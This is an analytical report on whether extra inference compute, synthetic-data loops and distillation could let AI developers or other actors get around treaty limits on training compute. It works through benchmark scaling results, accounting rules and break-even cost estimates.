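Formal mathematics largely avoids the problems of bad checking and accumulating errors, because a proof checker rejects every faulty step. The only remaining limit is whether the model can find a proof, and in 2026 the best models found many. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer can check.

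According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The number of prompts is a poor measure of the inference compute used, since one prompt can start a very long run. More is known about Anthropic's two Fermat projects. Agents wrote billions of tokens in each.

These results don't show that inference compute can replace training compute. OpenAI used a model stronger than any it had released, and Anthropic's second project used an early version of its newest model. To test substitution, someone would have to give the same work to a model trained with far less compute and see whether it could do as well by using more tokens.

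McFadyen and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models, but the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. These figures are rough because the comparison used only 12 problems, though they suggest that a weaker model can plateau even when its answers are easy to check.

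Even where gains continue, they may require much more compute. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, predicts that people could keep adding compute to formal proofs and easily checked software, but with much worse returns than at first.

### Software and cybersecurity

McFadyen and colleagues measured how scores changed when they raised the token budget above what evaluators usually allow. The table gives averages for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Because the budgets grew by very different factors, the fourth column scales each gain to a tenfold increase in budget.

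| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Still rising at the highest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | One of six without feedback |
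| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

A model counted as having reached a plateau if it gained less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget there rose by just 37%. Converting it to a gain per tenfold increase requires extrapolation, but the result is consistent with the finding that all six models were still improving.

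In half of the runs, the models were told after each submission whether it was correct. This feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra tokens added 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is usually unavailable for new problems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the clearest continued gains in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the security company Irregular, tested models at far higher token budgets than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less, and before November 2025 many levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. In McFadyen and colleagues'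 analysis of AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had estimated that, at the lower budget, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so using 20 times as many tokens raised the horizon by roughly as much as a year of new models. But AISI describes 2.5 million tokens as a relatively low limit, so part of the gain comes from no longer cutting agents off mid-task.

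On a long simulated attack, using a newer model made a much larger difference than raising the token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on a 32-step attack on a practice network, which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Even if GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from ten times as many tokens, it would have reached only 2.7 steps. McFadyen and colleagues later found that three of five models were still improving on this task at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest, which seemed to lack the ability to go further, and the newest, which had levelled off near the top.

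METR's software tests, by contrast, showed little gain from raising already high token limits. METR (2026) notes that its 2025 time-horizon measurements used token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. When a researcher raised Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens for METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the model's time horizon barely changed. Part of the disagreement with AISI may be due to METR's starting limit, which was more than three times AISI's lower budget.

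The way agents use the tokens also matters. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) reports that METR staff had expected results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to level off with more tokens. Results from a single attempt usually did. But the agent can see its score as it works, so a simple program can run many attempts and keep the best, and results with that method kept improving. The staff say the limits of adding tokens are still unclear.

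Budgets are now much larger than in any of these comparisons. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped develop, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, which Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, though Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains most of the results. The best score was 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Clark's *Import AI 466* (2026).

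High token counts on long tasks are weak evidence for the loophole, because a large job needs many tokens even when the model finds each part easy. AISI estimates that an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. A model with more training would still have to write a whole program, so the length of the job doesn't show that inference is making up for missing training. Token counts can also overstate the compute that agents use. Vaughan reports that newly written text was only about 0.5% of the total on SWE-Marathon. The rest was earlier text that the agent read again, and a provider can often store the results of processing that text instead of repeating the work.

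### From types of task to types of risk

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 study of imperfect verifiers, argue with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The flat results on HealthBench and the code that maintainers would reject both fit this view.

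Other results from McFadyen and colleagues fit less well with the idea that extra inference compute helps most where answers are easy to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 8.3 points from extra tokens without feedback on whether their answers were right. Newer models solved more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks in that analysis, including HealthBench. The increase was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where tests check the code, than on HealthBench, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain the progress. A small pilot suggested that a model choosing among its own answers could often avoid replacing a good one with a worse one.

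The chasm concerns progress from one model to the next, but the loophole depends on how much extra inference helps a single model. Better training could make models much stronger at open-ended work without making extra inference any more useful for that work.

Among dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks are the most like a checkable task, because an agent can often tell quickly whether a step worked and try again if it didn't. AISI found continued gains on these tasks. It warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold used in risk assessment. Retrying may work less well on real targets than on practice networks, because failed attempts can alert defenders.

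AI research is partly checkable, because a program can score many small experiments. METR staff think extra tokens are well suited to experiments that benefit from trying many options that each take few resources to test. But some ideas can be properly tested only in a large training run, which takes weeks and many chips, and a cap on training would restrict those tests too.

Making a biological or chemical weapon depends more on specific knowledge and physical work. Villalobos and Atkinson's usual estimate of what inference can replace excludes tasks that need specific facts. More reasoning might improve a plan, as the gains on Humanity's Last Exam suggest, but only a laboratory test can show whether the plan works. If each plan has a 1% chance of success and takes a week to test, a group that tests one at a time needs 100 weeks for a 63% chance of finding one that works. More tokens would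 shorten this only by producing better plans. A computer simulation could check plans much faster, but if it accepted bad plans more often than the model wrote good ones, most of the plans it accepted would fail in the laboratory.

Manipulating people and planning over months or years are also hard to check, because the results come late and depend on many things besides the plan. AISI expects extra compute to help less where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. A training cap of 10^24 FLOP might therefore limit dangers that depend on laboratory work or human reactions, but extra inference compute could help a model trained under the same cap much more with cyberattacks.

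## Can inference compute be used to train a stronger model below the line?

A user who gets better answers from extra inference compute has to use that extra compute again on every new problem. A developer can instead use it once to run a model on many problems, keep the best outputs, and train a model on them so that it does about as well with an ordinary amount of inference. Whether this gets around a limit on training compute depends on whether the limit counts the compute used to generate the training data.

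### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Ord describes its training as a loop of two steps, amplification and distillation.

The network, which both proposed moves and estimated who would win, started with random parameters. In the amplification step, two copies played 25,000 games against each other, and before each move a search program ran the network thousands of times. The search found better moves than the network had first proposed. In the distillation step, training brought the network's proposals closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual results. The next 25,000 games started with this improved network, so the search found even better moves.

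After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Its strength levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of the loop. By then its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Ord puts the best human players in the low 3,000s, so the network alone had reached professional strength.

However, the network never learned to do everything the search could do. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000. Go also suits the loop unusually well because its rules determine who won each game, and those results correct the network's mistakes.

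### The same loop in language models

Developers can train a model on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Ord describes a developer who has a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, tests them, and adds the best to the pre-training data for the next model. For writing that can't be tested this way, such as essays, a model could draft and edit many pieces and keep those it rates highest. Ord doesn't think this use matters much for governance by itself, because it mainly relieves a shortage of good text and so lets developers go back to larger pre-training runs, which count towards a threshold.

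Fine-tuning on selected reasoning is closer to AlphaGo Zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made specialists in six fields, including mathematics and programming, from one pre-trained model, giving each a large amount of reinforcement learning. The specialists then wrote training data for the final model. Models trained on that data did only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

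Each step of reinforcement learning is a small version of the loop. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Sampling several answers and favouring the better ones is a weak form of amplification, and updating the parameters distils the improvement into the model.

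For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N. If a developer trains once on every attempt, generation takes a quarter of the total compute. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes 77%. Chips also run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so generation's share of chip time can be higher than its share of compute.

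A poor verifier does lasting damage here, because training on the wrong answers it accepts changes the model's parameters. If it accepts more wrong answers than the model writes correct ones, most of the answers the developer trains on will be wrong.

### How much compute developers spend this way

Reinforcement learning took very little of the compute for the first reasoning models, but by late 2025 that had changed at some companies. xAI published a chart suggesting that it used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. Ord puts the amount at roughly 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that the leading companies were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training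 Is the Moat* (2026), the software company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training its base model.

These figures may leave out data that a company generated beforehand. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research compute went to the final training of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much went to synthetic data. The estimates also measure spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to get fewer operations per dollar than a final run does.

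### How much capability reinforcement learning buys

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning improves models little for the compute it uses. The evidence comes mainly from two charts OpenAI published with o1. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. The second slope is about half as steep, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 shows a similar slope for reinforcement learning.

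Ord then combines this with the older estimates that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more pre-training:

- 100 times more pre-training ≈ 1,000 times more inference ≈ 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning

On this account, early gains took little extra compute only because developers had been using almost none for reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much compute.

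*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives Ord's explanation. In pre-training, the model gets about 3 bits of information from each token, by Ord's estimate. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, it gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can run to 10,000 tokens, or more than a million for long agent tasks. Ord adds that a bit about whether a solution worked may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a web comment, and that partial credit would supply more bits.

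Readers challenged the argument in the online discussion of the essay *How well does RL scale?* (2025). One pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't explain a shallower slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve would move sideways and stay just as steep. The inefficiency has to get worse during training, which would happen if attempts kept getting longer.

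Ord agreed and gave the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose attempts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute rises as n², so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if attempts stayed the same length. The reader guessed that reinforcement learning would eventually need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pre-training for the same gain, rather than the three times Ord had given. At that rate, matching 100 times more pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million times more.

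Epoch AI replied that the data are too limited for strong conclusions, since Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on their axes. It cited small experiments in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. OpenAI also had little reason to save compute on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total.

Another reader objected that reinforcement learning raises the plateau, so that a model can do things its predecessor could not do with any amount of inference. Ord accepted that it lets models make use of much longer reasoning, but said that most of the benefit appears only when somebody pays for that reasoning. The loop is meant to give a developer the same performance without the extra inference, and if Ord is right, reinforcement learning by itself achieves only part of that.

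The inefficiency Ord describes applies to finding good reasoning by trial and error. Once a model has written that reasoning down, another model can learn from it by ordinary next-token training, which provides a training signal at every token. Microsoft relied heavily on such data for Phi-4-reasoning, which helps explain why its reasoning stage took so little compute. A limit that counts only the second model's training therefore leaves out the more compute-intensive step of finding the reasoning.

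### Does generating the data count as training?

Suppose a developer has a compute-optimal model with about 65 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer uses 10^25 FLOP of inference to have the model attempt problems with checkable answers, which generates about 77 trillion tokens. The developer then trains the model on the best of them in a final run of 10^23 FLOP, the most that the MIRI team's treaty would allow for post-training. That is enough compute to train on 258 billion tokens, so the developer can keep about one token in every 300.

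The total depends on the counting rule:

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Within a limit of 10^24? | Within a limit of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final run only | 1.0 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-training and the final run | 6.0 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Both, plus writing the text that the developer kept | 6.3 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Both, plus writing all the text | 1.06 × 10^25 | No | No |

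In the third row, the developer counts the data but not the failed attempts, even though it had to make those attempts to find the good answers. A rule that mentions synthetic data but not rejected attempts could therefore miss nearly all of the compute.

At best, the new model would do in one attempt what the old one did in 300. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 300 times as much inference compute is equivalent to increasing training compute by about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the model would perform like one trained with about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The real gain would probably be smaller, since AlphaGo Zero's network played far worse alone than with search, and it might not extend beyond the kinds of problem in the data. But a user could run the new model with more inference compute to improve its results further, and the developer could repeat the process.

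Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, but the EU's AI Act does list synthetic data generation among the activities to include. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including teacher models and discarded work. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for permitting what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains on another model's outputs and leaves out the compute that went into that model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, even though R1's outputs helped to train V3.

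They would also require itemised reports that an auditor can check, and separate thresholds for money and compute. If there were only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by paying people to write more of the text, which is expensive but takes no compute, or by having machines write more of it, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a stricter definition of training compute that would count every computation that could have affected the finished model, including those behind any AI outputs in its training data, unless a person had significantly changed those outputs. This closes the gap in principle, but few developers could trace their data that far back. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a Z.ai model, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. Z.ai may have deliberately trained it on Claude's outputs, or the model may have learned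 this from AI-written text on the web.

Inference done for customers is also hard to account for, because a company might answer a billion questions from customers and later train on the best answers. Counting all that inference could put a small model over the line just because the service was popular, but exempting it would let a developer generate its training data by running a cheap public service.

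### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation doesn't have to be part of a loop. A small student model might stay below the line even though the stronger teacher model it learned from is above it.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this way can save up to about ten times the training compute. They describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. They also cover two related techniques from reinforcement learning: kickstarting, in which a student learns from trained agents but can go on to surpass them, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one. Their examples vary widely:

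- **Distillation:** The best distilled models in one experiment matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times. Orca, a model trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- **Kickstarting:** A student matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.
- **Reincarnation:** The saving was 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent, and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

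Some of their other examples show only that a student was smaller than its teacher, not that it reached equal capability with less compute. The tenfold figure is therefore better read as a favourable case than a typical one.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the saving more carefully. They used students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and trained each student on its teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. When the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation beat ordinary training until student compute reached a threshold that grew with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well. If the teacher had to be trained for just one student, training the student directly was better. A stronger teacher could also produce a worse student, because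 the student lacked the capacity to imitate it.

For a single student, therefore, distillation saves compute only if the teacher's training is left out of the count. A rule that counted all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would remove the advantage. But these experiments used small models and measured how well they predicted text, so they don't establish how well a student can learn long reasoning.

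Developers can also train on the outputs of a model that someone else trained. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic hasn't published the length of those exchanges or the size of its models. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens and the teacher was a compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP, generating them took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the teacher's training compute. Counting data generation toward a training limit would add little in such a case, because the data's value comes from the teacher's training.

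Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The rules could cover a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, whether or not the teacher had been released, or the threshold for distilled models could be ten times lower. Either remedy would be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to someone else.

Teacher models that predate a rule are a separate problem. Casper and colleagues would exempt models and data that anyone can already obtain for free, partly because their records are often poor and partly because everyone already has access to that level of capability. The exemption wouldn't cover anything the developer had released in roughly the previous six months, so it couldn't publish a half-finished model to leave it out of the total. This exemption makes sense for a threshold, but under a cap it would let a developer build on any strong model that was public when the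 cap took effect. Copying that model would mostly spread its existing capabilities, and the developer would need amplification to go well beyond them.

Distilled models may also be weaker than they look. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also says that below some size, a model is probably too small for strong general work as an agent, no matter how its developer distils it.

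### Is anyone running the loop?

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data and found that the conditions for it are in place. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the compute-optimal size, and developers train them on more and more tokens, which makes them cheap to run. The cost of reaching a given level of performance on a set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year. Generating large amounts of good reasoning is therefore getting much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the loop itself can't be seen in the data.

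This is weak evidence that developers are running it. Companies with many users would build small, heavily trained models anyway. The rate of 73 is also very uncertain. Other ways of averaging the same data gave 27 and 32,000, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is 5 to 10 times a year. Part of any fall in price comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of operations and so don't help a developer stay below a limit that counts data generation in FLOP.

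Epoch AI gives an example of newer models needing less inference for the same result. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. Distillation could have contributed, but so could a larger model or better data.

In October 2025 Ord noted that no company had visibly made the full loop work for language models, and warned that it might stall after a few rounds, need ever larger models, or work only in fields such as mathematics. DeepSeek's report two months later describes something close to one full round, in which specialist models improve through reinforcement learning and pass their skills to a general model. But V3.2 still reasons at length, and an experimental version that DeepSeek allowed to write longer answers did better, reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 International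 Mathematical Olympiad. Training on the amplified results didn't remove the benefit of more inference, as was also the case with AlphaGo Zero.

One round is also far fewer than the 1,160 that AlphaGo Zero needed. To show that the loop can improve a model far beyond what a training limit would otherwise allow, a developer would have to keep the model's size fixed, repeat the process many times, and publish the compute and results for each round. A company could do all of this without releasing a model, which is one reason Ord thinks companies should have to disclose what their internal systems can do.

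## Who could use the loophole, and what would it cost?

A developer pays to train a model once, but someone has to pay for inference on every task. Replacing training compute with inference compute therefore lowers the upfront cost but raises the cost of each task. This saves money if the model performs only a few tasks, but costs more overall if it performs billions.

Ord calculates a model's lifetime compute as its training compute plus the number of tasks times the compute per task. If the owner needs only one answer, the model can write trillions of tokens, as many as its training data contained, and add only about a third to the total. If the owner increases inference for every user, even doubling it can add a lot to the total. Once inference makes up most of the total, ten times more inference per task raises the total almost tenfold, while ten times more training compute raises it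 only about threefold, because the larger model uses about three times as much compute per token.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer can train a compute-optimal model with either 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. By the square-root rule, the larger model needs about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per token and the smaller about 5.8 × 10^11. The larger uses 10,000 tokens per task, and the smaller matches it with 14 to 25 times as many, a range based on Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA token counts and stated exchange rate. The smaller model uses less compute overall until the number of tasks reaches:

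- Break-even = training compute saved ÷ extra inference compute per task

| | Larger model | Smaller model, 14 times the tokens | Smaller model, 25 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 140,000 | 250,000 |
| FLOP per task | 1.8 × 10^16 | 8.1 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Total FLOP after 1 million tasks | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
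| Total FLOP after 1 billion tasks | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Total FLOP after 10 billion tasks | 2.8 × 10^26 | 8.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Break-even with the larger model | | 1.4 billion tasks | 0.7 billion tasks |

At Heim and Koessler's training prices, the developer saves $63 million at the start and then pays an extra 4 to 9 cents per task.

This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that the two models perform equally well at these token counts, although the ratio comes from one benchmark with much shorter answers. It also leaves out input text and assumes that a FLOP costs the same in inference as in training. If chips did only a third as much work per hour during inference as during training, the break-even points would fall to about 480 million and 240 million tasks.

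The break-even number of tasks also depends on their length. If the larger model needed a million tokens per task, break-even would come at 14 million or 7 million tasks. At either task length, the larger model would have generated about 14 trillion or 7 trillion tokens by then, a total that is easier to compare with real use.

A developer that only wants to save compute has little reason to cut training below 10^25 FLOP, so it would do so mainly because a rule required it. Cutting training from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP saves 90% of the original compute, and cutting it to 10^24 saves another 9%. If the same token ratio applied to the second cut as well, which is doubtful, the smallest model would lose its advantage after 90 million to 290 million tasks.

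### A company serving the public

Companies with many users soon pass the break-even point. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Google handles about 1.2 billion tokens per second, and estimates that perhaps 130 million are output. At that rate, Google would generate 14 trillion tokens in about 31 hours. Many of its answers are short search summaries that don't need a large model, but even a company with 1% of that output would break even in two to four months.

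After that, the company would lose more with every request. In the example, the same chips complete an eighth to a quarter as many tasks with the smaller model. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply capacity 3.4-fold, though it called its demand figures highly uncertain.

A popular service therefore has a reason to train more, which is the opposite of using the loophole. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute let it cut inference compute to a tenth, it could use 10 units for each and give users the same quality for 20 units instead of 101.

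But a company can give some users more inference than others. Ord notes that it could use 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple request, and that OpenAI was charging ten times more for access to its most inference-heavy models. A company could therefore keep a model below the limit on training compute and, as Villalobos and Atkinson suggested, reserve the stronger results for a few customers, at a price that covers the extra compute.

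### A company using its own models for research

Research is a better use for the loophole because a company pays for the inference once and can then reuse the result. A faster training method, for example, speeds up every later training run. In a comment on the early 2025 forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern argued that high running costs are a reason for a company to keep a model private and use its compute to improve the next model instead of serving customers.

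How long such a company would stay below break-even depends on how heavily its staff use the model. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Assuming one output token for every 25 input tokens, about 2.3 trillion of those were output tokens, so Meta would pass break-even in three to six months. A research group of 1,000 people, each using about a million output tokens a day as Meta's employees did, would take 20 to 39 years.

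That period could shrink quickly, because researchers are handing more of their work to agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. If the group of 1,000 started at a billion tokens a day and doubled its use monthly, it would break even in eight or nine months. The loophole therefore saves compute for a small research staff or a few hard problems, but not for a company that automates most of its research.

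A company that wants to avoid a legal limit might keep paying for extra inference past the break-even point. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. One percent of a year's spending at that rate would be about $400 million, almost six times Heim and Koessler's estimate for a complete 10^26 FLOP training run. Companies of this size can afford the extra inference, but they have to take the chips from paying customers or other research.

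### A state programme

A government may care about a few tasks, such as breaking into a rival's networks, and not need to profit from them. If a treaty forbids the larger model, the government can also ignore the break-even point. It is still limited by the chips and electricity it controls and by the plateau in what the smaller model can do.

Those chips could supply a lot of compute. Huawei has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the largest known site had the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. If Colossus 2 is at least that large, Horinger has the equivalent of at least 49,000 H100s.

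Running at 10% utilisation (a tenth of their peak speed), 49,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is enough for a compute-optimal model trained on 10^25 FLOP to write the 2 billion tokens of Anthropic's second Fermat project more than 130,000 times. Agents read far more than they write, but even if the reading took 100 times as much compute as the writing, the site could complete over 1,000 such projects a year, provided the model were capable of the work. On the hardest projects, a model trained within the limit might fail however many times it tried.

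Relying on inference compute also favours states that already have the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that if one country stole another's model, the country with more chips and electricity might still benefit more from it. A state with few chips could concentrate them on a handful of problems, but it couldn't match a rival with far more chips across a whole economy or a large research programme.

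### A small group with open weights

A small group can avoid the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy. The group then doesn't need to calculate a break-even point, only how much inference it can afford.

A group with 16 H100s would have about the largest cluster that the treaty proposed by MIRI's team would leave unmonitored. At tens of thousands of dollars each, the chips would cost several hundred thousand dollars. At 10% utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A model with 5 billion active parameters, about as many as gpt-oss-120b uses, takes 10^10 FLOP per token, so the group could generate about 5 trillion tokens a year, or 14 billion a day. The same chips would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, even at 40% utilisation.

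With fourteen billion tokens a day, the group could make 10,000 attempts at a problem, using 1.4 million tokens on each. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, the group would have a 63% chance of solving the problem within a day, provided it could recognise the right answer. If it used 140,000 tokens per task, as the smaller model does in the break-even example, the group could complete about 36 million tasks a year.

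The group could also run a larger model. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI described in May as the most capable open model on its index, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. Stored at four bits per parameter, it takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. On the same assumptions, the group would get about 0.8 trillion tokens a year from it.

Long inputs would reduce these totals. In Epoch AI's estimates for newer Nvidia chips, output fell 40-fold when each request included 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000. An agent that stores the results of earlier reading would lose less, but 5 trillion tokens is reasonable only for work with fairly short contexts.

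*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued that terrorists who stole a leading model would struggle to pay for enough inference to make much use of it. That argument was more convincing when OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In a controlled test that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

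The Firefox test shows that a small group can afford a dangerous task, but it doesn't show that inference made up for missing training. GLM 5.3 is a strong model, and Epoch AI ranks its cyber abilities level with those of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Small groups benefit both from new open models and from running them for longer, and the new models may matter more.

### Falling prices

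The price of reaching a given level of performance is falling fast, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI's older estimates range from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, with a median of 50-fold. Ruiloba Portilla's median of 73-fold lies within that range. A figure of 32,000-fold from the same data depended heavily on o1, which was so expensive that later models made the price appear to collapse.

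More cautious estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that it fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in under 18 months.

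Timing explains part of the disagreement. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year when models first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. An estimate of the rate based on recent achievements will therefore be much higher than one based on older achievements.

The number of tasks at break-even rises only if inference becomes more efficient relative to training, so these rates don't translate directly into a longer break-even period. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training and inference alike, which leaves that number unchanged, and a price cut forced by competition doesn't change the compute. If both models in the example needed a tenth as much compute per task and training stayed the same, the smaller one would keep its advantage for 7 billion to 14 billion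 tasks.

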